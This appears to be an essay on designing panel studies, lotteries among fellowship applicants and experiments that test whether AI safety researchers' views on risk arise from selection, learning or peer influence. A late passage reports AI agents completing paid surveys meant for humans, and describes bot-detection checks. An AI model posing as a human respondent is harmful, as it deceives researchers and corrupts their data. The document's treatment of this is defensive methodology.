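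The other difficulty is that so few people enter the field. Suppose one in ten American high-school seniors enlists and one in 5,000 becomes an AI safety researcher. A survey of 16,000 seniors would include about 1,600 future soldiers and three future safety researchers. Even a survey aimed at people entering AI would need about 1,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.11 standard deviations, like the one between German recruits and civilians. That assumes answers given two years apart have a correlation of 0.6.

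Ash and colleagues could study a profession with only about 860 members at any one time because each judge had made many decisions. Their data covered about 200,000 appeals cases and a million criminal sentences. AI researchers also publish a lot, but their papers seldom give a probability of catastrophe, so someone would have to keep asking them for one.

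## Designing a study of AI researchers

To learn what AI researchers believed before they entered the field, a research team has to question people who might enter it, then wait to see who does. Six years would be long enough for a second-year student to graduate, take a job and, in some cases, leave it. Throughout that time, the team would keep asking everyone the same questions, including those who went into other fields.

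### Whom to recruit

The team should recruit both computing students and applicants to AI safety fellowships. Most students have not yet chosen a field, and those who enter other fields form a comparison group with similar training. But if only 3% of students went into AI safety, the team would need 7,200 students to find the 216 safety researchers that the calculation below requires. If a fifth of fellowship applicants entered the field, 1,080 would be enough. Many applicants, though, have already read the arguments and met people who believe them, so they can tell the team little about how those views first formed.

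A workable study could include 2,200 students and 1,100 applicants. If a tenth of the students became AI researchers, there would be 220 of them. Perhaps 66 of those would go into safety research, enough to estimate roughly, but not precisely, how much people's views change before they apply. Both proportions are guesses, which the team could replace with figures from universities' records of what their graduates do.

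The team should write to whole year groups, because members of an AI club would volunteer more readily than their classmates. Its invitations should not mention risk, just as AI Impacts' invitations did not. An independent university should contact fellowship applicants after they have applied and before they learn the result, and promise that nobody who selects fellows will see their answers. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts fellowships by how much preparation they expect, so the team could use it to find applicants at different stages.

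### What to ask every year

The core questions should stay the same for all six years.

| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Timelines | By what year is there a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of an AI system on the market that beats a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost? |
| Catastrophe | How likely is AI to cause, by 2050 and by 2100, a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years? |
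| Catastrophe under two scenarios | The same, if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and if it is rapid |
| Extinction | AI Impacts' question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment |
| Present capabilities | How long a software task, in hours of skilled human work, can the best public AI system complete four times out of five? |
| The coming year | How likely is each of ten events that will be settled within 12 months? |

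The timeline definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists when most of them would agree that such a system existed. A new study should ask when the system will exist, because forecasts of a panel's opinion could change whenever its membership does.

The catastrophe questions follow the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Its median expert gave such a catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A student who accepts both figures could raise her overall estimate just by coming to expect faster progress. Without the scenario questions, the team could mistake this for a change in how dangerous she thinks AI would be at a given pace of progress.

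The one-year forecasts help tell learning from socialization. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes paying panelists partly by accuracy, under rules that reward people for stating what they believe. One such rule penalizes a forecaster by the squared difference between her probability and the outcome. If an event happens, someone who gave it 80% loses 0.04 and someone who gave it 50% loses 0.25. People who learn about AI in the field should come to forecast it better than similar people outside. People who only absorb their colleagues' opinions should move towards those opinions without becoming more accurate, unless the colleagues happen to be right. Skill at one-year forecasts would show that someone had learned something, though it may not carry over to forecasting catastrophes this century.

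Each year the team should also record what people have read, whom they talk to about AI and where they work. The reading list should include a few invented titles to identify people who tick everything. Participants could name the five people they discuss AI with most, and say how worried each one seems and whether they chose to spend time with that person or a manager put them together. The first survey should measure traits that could shape both friendships and opinions, such as a taste for long theoretical arguments.

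Participants should answer the core questions twice at the start, two weeks apart, to measure random variation in their answers. After that, one survey a year is enough, plus a short one whenever somebody changes jobs. NIMLAS's *Attrition Research Review* (2026) distinguishes losing track of participants from knowing where they are and getting no reply. A message between surveys that asks only for new contact details helps keep track of people, and short, well-paid surveys may encourage them to reply.

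### How many people the study needs

Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give a formula for comparing the average change in two groups. With differences measured in standard deviations, it becomes

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (2 − 2ρ) / d².

Here n is the number of people in each group who answer both surveys, d is the smallest difference in change between groups that the team wants to detect, and ρ is the correlation between people's answers in the two surveys. z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d. The formula includes the term 2 − 2ρ because a change is easier to detect when people's answers are steadier.

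If d is 0.25 and ρ is 0.7, n is 2 × 7.85 × 0.6 / 0.0625, or about 151. If 30% of people drop out, the team has to recruit 151 / 0.7, or about 216, in each group. To detect a difference half as large, the team would need four times as many people.

The practical size of a change of a quarter of a standard deviation depends on how widely opinions vary. If the standard deviation of people's log-odds is 1.5, an increase of that size multiplies the odds by about 1.45, which raises an estimate of 5% to about 7%. A team interested only in larger changes could study fewer people.

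The assumed correlation of 0.7 may be too high. Walters and colleagues collected 464 correlations from 20 medical trials and found an average of 0.50, with lower values when the surveys were further apart. At 0.5, the study needs 252 people in each group, or 360 to allow for dropouts. Those trials measured patients' health and followed them for at most two years, so a pilot with AI questions would be a better guide.

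A 30% loss is plausible for the first few surveys. The number of experts completing the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's surveys fell by 23% after the first and by another 4% after the second, about 26% in total. *Background and Methodology of the 2024 annual survey* reports that 75% to 81% of the people invited took part in each wave of a German health panel, more than the 65% its planners had allowed for. Over six years the losses could be greater. Recruiting more people keeps the results precise but does not correct the bias if the people who drop out have changed their minds more than the rest.

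### A lottery among near-tied applicants

Even a well-run panel can't rule out that the people who joined would have changed their views anyway. Random selection can rule this out, as it did for Danish conscripts. For example, a fellowship mentor with three places could name two applicants she definitely wants and four others she would be equally happy to have. The team would then draw one of the four at random for the third place, and all four would answer the questions before the draw and every year afterwards.

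Fellowships already make enough close decisions to settle some of them by lottery. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 2,203 people applied to its summer 2026 programme. Its research groups ranked 189 of them, and MATS made offers to 126 and put 63 on a waiting list. Drawing lots among the 63 people on the waiting list and the 63 lowest-ranked people with offers would give two arms of 63.

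A one-place difference near the bottom of a mentor's ranking probably means little. Some mentors will object that the people they ranked higher are better, and they may be right about the top of the list. But MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Those ratings cover only people who got in, so predictions across all applicants might be better.

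The draw determines who gets the fellowship but only partly determines who enters the field. If 90% of winners and 30% of losers go into AI safety, winning raises the chance of entry by 60 percentage points. If the field changes its members' views by 0.25 standard deviations, winners and losers would then differ by an average of only 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.15, standard deviations. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so the team has to divide 151 by 0.6², or 0.36, which gives about 419 people in each arm.

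| Design | People needed in each group | With 30% dropping out |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants and non-entrants, correlation 0.7 | 151 | 216 |
| Entrants and non-entrants, correlation 0.5 | 252 | 360 |
| Lottery, 90% and 30% enter the field | 419 | 599 |
| The same lottery, adjusting for first answers | 356 | 509 |

The last row uses another formula from Walters and colleagues, which replaces 2 − 2ρ with 1 − ρ². It applies when the team compares final answers after adjusting for first answers. This works well for a lottery, since both arms start with the same views on average. But people who choose to enter AI safety probably start out more worried than those who don't, and *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that people's changes are nearly always related to where they began, partly through regression to the mean. When groups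 start far apart, comparing changes and adjusting for first answers can give different results, so the team should report both.

Each round of MATS would supply 63 people per arm, so recruiting even 356 per arm would take six rounds. Several fellowships would have to pool their draws and agree on how to treat applicants who lose the draw but win a place elsewhere, since strong applicants have many alternatives. If 60% of those who lost the draw entered the field anyway, the study would need about 1,675 people in each arm instead of 419.

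The team must compare everyone who won with everyone who lost, whatever they did next. If winning matters only because it leads people to enter the field, dividing the difference by 0.6 estimates the effect of entering. A winner who never works in AI safety but feels grateful to the people who chose her would violate that assumption.

### Applicants on either side of a cut-off

If a programme refuses to admit applicants by lottery, the team can compare those who scored just above its cut-off with those who scored just below. If 70 points earns a place, somebody with 71 is probably much like somebody with 69. Higher scorers may differ in their views for other reasons, so the team has to estimate how views vary with scores on each side of the cut-off and look for a jump at 70. This makes the result less precise than a lottery would. If scores are evenly spread and the relationship on each side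 is a straight line, the team needs about four times as many people for the same precision.

The cut-off also has to decide who gets in. MATS uses a composite score to choose which applicants its research groups will consider. That cut-off would work poorly, despite the thousands of numerical scores available, because MATS found that the groups ranked almost none of the lowest scorers who passed it. Even if being just above the line led 2% more people to enter the field, the team would need about 377,000 people on each side before allowing for the loss of precision. The line between offers and the waiting list is much more useful, although waitlisted people who later get a place would weaken the comparison.

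Reviewers can spoil the design by raising the scores of applicants they favour to get them over the cutoff. An unusual number of applicants just above the cutoff would be a warning sign, as would a difference between applicants just above and just below it in their first answers about AI.

Lotteries and cut-offs both estimate effects only for marginal applicants, whose admission could depend on a small change in luck or score. They don't cover strong applicants, who would get in either way, or computer scientists who would never apply. They also don't measure the effect of first hearing the arguments, because applicants have usually heard them already. A lottery could therefore find a small effect even if first hearing the arguments, say at age nineteen, had a large one.

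### Separating evidence from colleagues

A fellowship exposes people to technical evidence and worried colleagues at the same time. A two-by-two experiment could separate their effects. Researchers would recruit computing graduates outside AI safety and randomly assign each one to receive technical evidence, contact with a safety research group, both, or neither.

The evidence could be ten hours spent examining test results and running small experiments on AI models. A worried researcher and an unworried one should choose the material together to keep it balanced. Participants who aren't assigned the evidence spend ten hours on databases instead. Those assigned to contact have a weekly lunch with a safety group for ten weeks, while the others have lunch with researchers from another part of computing, so all participants get the same amount of work and friendly company.

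Suppose that after a year, average estimates of catastrophic risk have risen by 1 point in the group that got neither evidence nor contact, 4 points in the group that got only evidence, and 5 points in the group that got only contact. Evidence then adds 3 points and contact adds 4. If the two effects are additive, the average should rise by 8 points in the group that got both.

| Result | What it would suggest |
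|---|---|
| Evidence changes estimates and contact doesn't | Learning, which could also happen outside the field |
| Contact changes estimates and evidence doesn't | Socialization, or knowledge that was missing from the materials |
| Both change estimates, and the effects add up | Evidence and contact each have their own effect |
| People who get both change much more than the sum | Colleagues help people to understand evidence, or make them readier to accept it |
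| Neither changes estimates | Selection becomes more likely, unless ten weeks is too short |

Evidence could also lower people's estimates, which would be just as much a sign of learning.

Contact also conveys information, so its effect is harder to interpret. Over lunch, a researcher may mention an unpublished result or explain why a popular safety method keeps failing. Her worry is also evidence if she knows more than her guest. In *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects*, Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues (2014) faced a similar problem with pairs of investors. When one investor chose to buy an asset, chance decided whether the purchase went through. Some peers therefore learned only that their friend had wanted the asset, while others learned that the friend now owned it. Both the information and the friend's ownership affected what the peers bought.

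A study of AI could borrow this idea by adding two groups. One would see the safety researchers' estimates but not meet the researchers. The other would read transcripts of the lunches, with names and small talk removed. If the transcripts changed people's minds as much as the lunches did, the content of the conversations would explain the change. If only the lunches changed minds, a sense of belonging would be the more likely cause, though tone of voice and the chance to ask questions could also matter.

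The basic experiment would need about 302 people to detect an effect of 0.25 standard deviations from either evidence or contact, because each comparison uses all the participants, half on each side. Detecting an extra effect of the same size from combining evidence and contact would take about 1,206 people. The team should spread the lunches over 30 or so research groups, since one charismatic host could otherwise produce the whole result.

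### What could go wrong

Staff at AI companies may not say what they think, or may not answer at all. Murphy and colleagues found that people at leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the experts invited to their panel but only 8% of those who responded, so they were roughly 40% as likely to respond as everyone else. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. Reweighting the answers to correct for these differences hardly changed the averages, but it can't show what the staff who didn't respond believe.

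If company staff give guarded answers, the survey data should show signs of it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its researcher surveys reports that respondents in 2023 answered on average 96% of the questions they saw, so company staff who skipped many more of the questions about risk would stand out. Their estimates might also change sharply in the first survey after they resign. New colleagues could cause the same change, so the team should ask people who have left whether their earlier answers were frank.

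Repeated interviews could also distort the results, because they may prompt reflection that changes attitudes, an effect called panel conditioning (*Monitoring Attitudes Over Time*, 2025). The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Pew Research Center (2021) gave some members of its American panel several more surveys than others and found no significant error from the extra ones. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) found convincing evidence of an effect on at least some questions. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2022) say the problem is most likely when surveys are close together, which favours yearly surveys over monthly ones.

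An accountant who never thinks about AI may learn more from the survey questions than a safety researcher does, which would make the field's effect look too small. If the questions affected both groups equally, their effect would cancel out when the team compared the groups' changes. To measure the questions' effect, the team could survey a random quarter of participants only in the first and last years. If their estimates rose by 3 points while those of similar people surveyed every year rose by 6, half of the 6-point rise came from the extra surveys. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, which followed Austrian voters, instead related the quality of people's answers to how many surveys they had completed. That costs less, but people who complete 23 surveys probably differ in other ways from those who give up after three.

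Major AI news can break during a survey or just after it. METR published a striking result for a new Anthropic model on May 8, 2026, three days before one of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's surveys closed. Two days after the next one closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The team should survey researchers and outsiders over the same month, inviting people on randomly assigned dates. If a powerful model came out halfway through, the people invited before and after its release would differ only by chance, so the team could measure how strongly researchers and outsiders each reacted. It should compare people by invitation date, not response date, because those who wait for the news before answering may be unusual.

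The meaning of a survey result can change unintentionally, even when the question stays the same. Murphy and colleagues asked experts what share of panelists would later say that the world was in a rapid-progress scenario, but first reported the answer as the chance of that scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected this after a reader objected, as recorded in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025). If a question becomes unusable, the team should give the old and new versions to random halves of the panel for at least one year. It should also keep people's job descriptions in their own words, since "AI safety" may cover different work in 2032.

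Another weakness of a paid survey of computing students is that some of them may have an AI agent fill it in. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) tested agents on a survey about AI that was meant for people. The survey included a visual trick to catch bots and asked respondents whether they had used AI, promising that an honest answer wouldn't affect their pay. A new panel could use both checks and add a short video call each year. Without such checks, researchers could mistake the effects of a model update for a change in students' views.

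### Confidentiality and pre-registration

An anonymous poll, like Kestin and Soares's at Harvard, protects people well but makes it hard to follow them for six years. A university with no stake in AI could instead keep names and answers in separate files and let only two people link them. Employers, funders and fellowship staff should get results only for groups of at least 20, because anyone at Company X could identify "the safety researcher who left in March." The RAND Forecasting Initiative promises to protect forecasters' identities and asks again before quoting them directly. That approach would also work for participants' written reasons in this study. When participants name colleagues, the team should replace those names with codes, since the colleagues haven't agreed to take part.

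Before the first survey, the team should publish its questions, its definitions of entering and leaving the field, and its planned analyses. Otherwise it could choose between percentage points and log-odds, or between comparison groups, after seeing which gave the most interesting result. If it tested ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and none of them had changed, it would have a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The team should also name one main question about timelines and one about risk, and say how it will treat an answer of 0%.

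The plan should also say what would count as no important effect. If the study finds a difference of 0.05 standard deviations and can rule out anything above 0.20, the field has probably not changed its members' views much on that question. If it can rule out only differences above 0.60, the question remains largely open. Researchers who favour different explanations could record their predictions when the plan is written, which would make it harder for all of them to claim later that the results support their own explanation.

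### Data that already exist

A team could start with people who have already been surveyed. MATS has the most promising records, because they include rejected applicants. In 2026 it asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how well it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) reports that research groups later ranked 15.1% of the best-matching fifth of applicants and 3.8% of the worst-matching fifth. Its figures imply an average score of about 69 for all applicants and 77 for those the groups ranked. Admission therefore favoured people who already agreed with the reference order, though they may also have been better researchers.

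With applicants' consent, the team could ask all 2,203 of them the same ranking question every year. It would have to add the questions on timelines and catastrophe, because agreeing with the reference order is not the same as giving a high estimate of risk, and because applicants had an incentive to guess what MATS wanted. The team would also need to follow unsuccessful applicants. MATS (2026) warns that the 123 people who answered its 2025 alumni survey were disproportionately engaged and successful.

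AI Impacts could recontact the researchers who answered its surveys between 2016 and 2024. Each person should get the same version of the survey as before, because if a question goes to a random quarter of people each time, only one in 16 of those who answer two surveys will get it twice. These researchers were all in the field when they first answered, but they could show how views change afterwards, especially if AI Impacts also traced those who had stopped publishing.

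The first three surveys of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel included 76 computer scientists and 76 people from the AI industry. If nobody dropped out, that would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations in how much the two groups' views change. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, could ask them when they entered AI and who their closest colleagues are, and record when they change employer. To measure what people believe before they enter the field, it would still need to recruit new participants from universities, because its current AI experts have already entered it.
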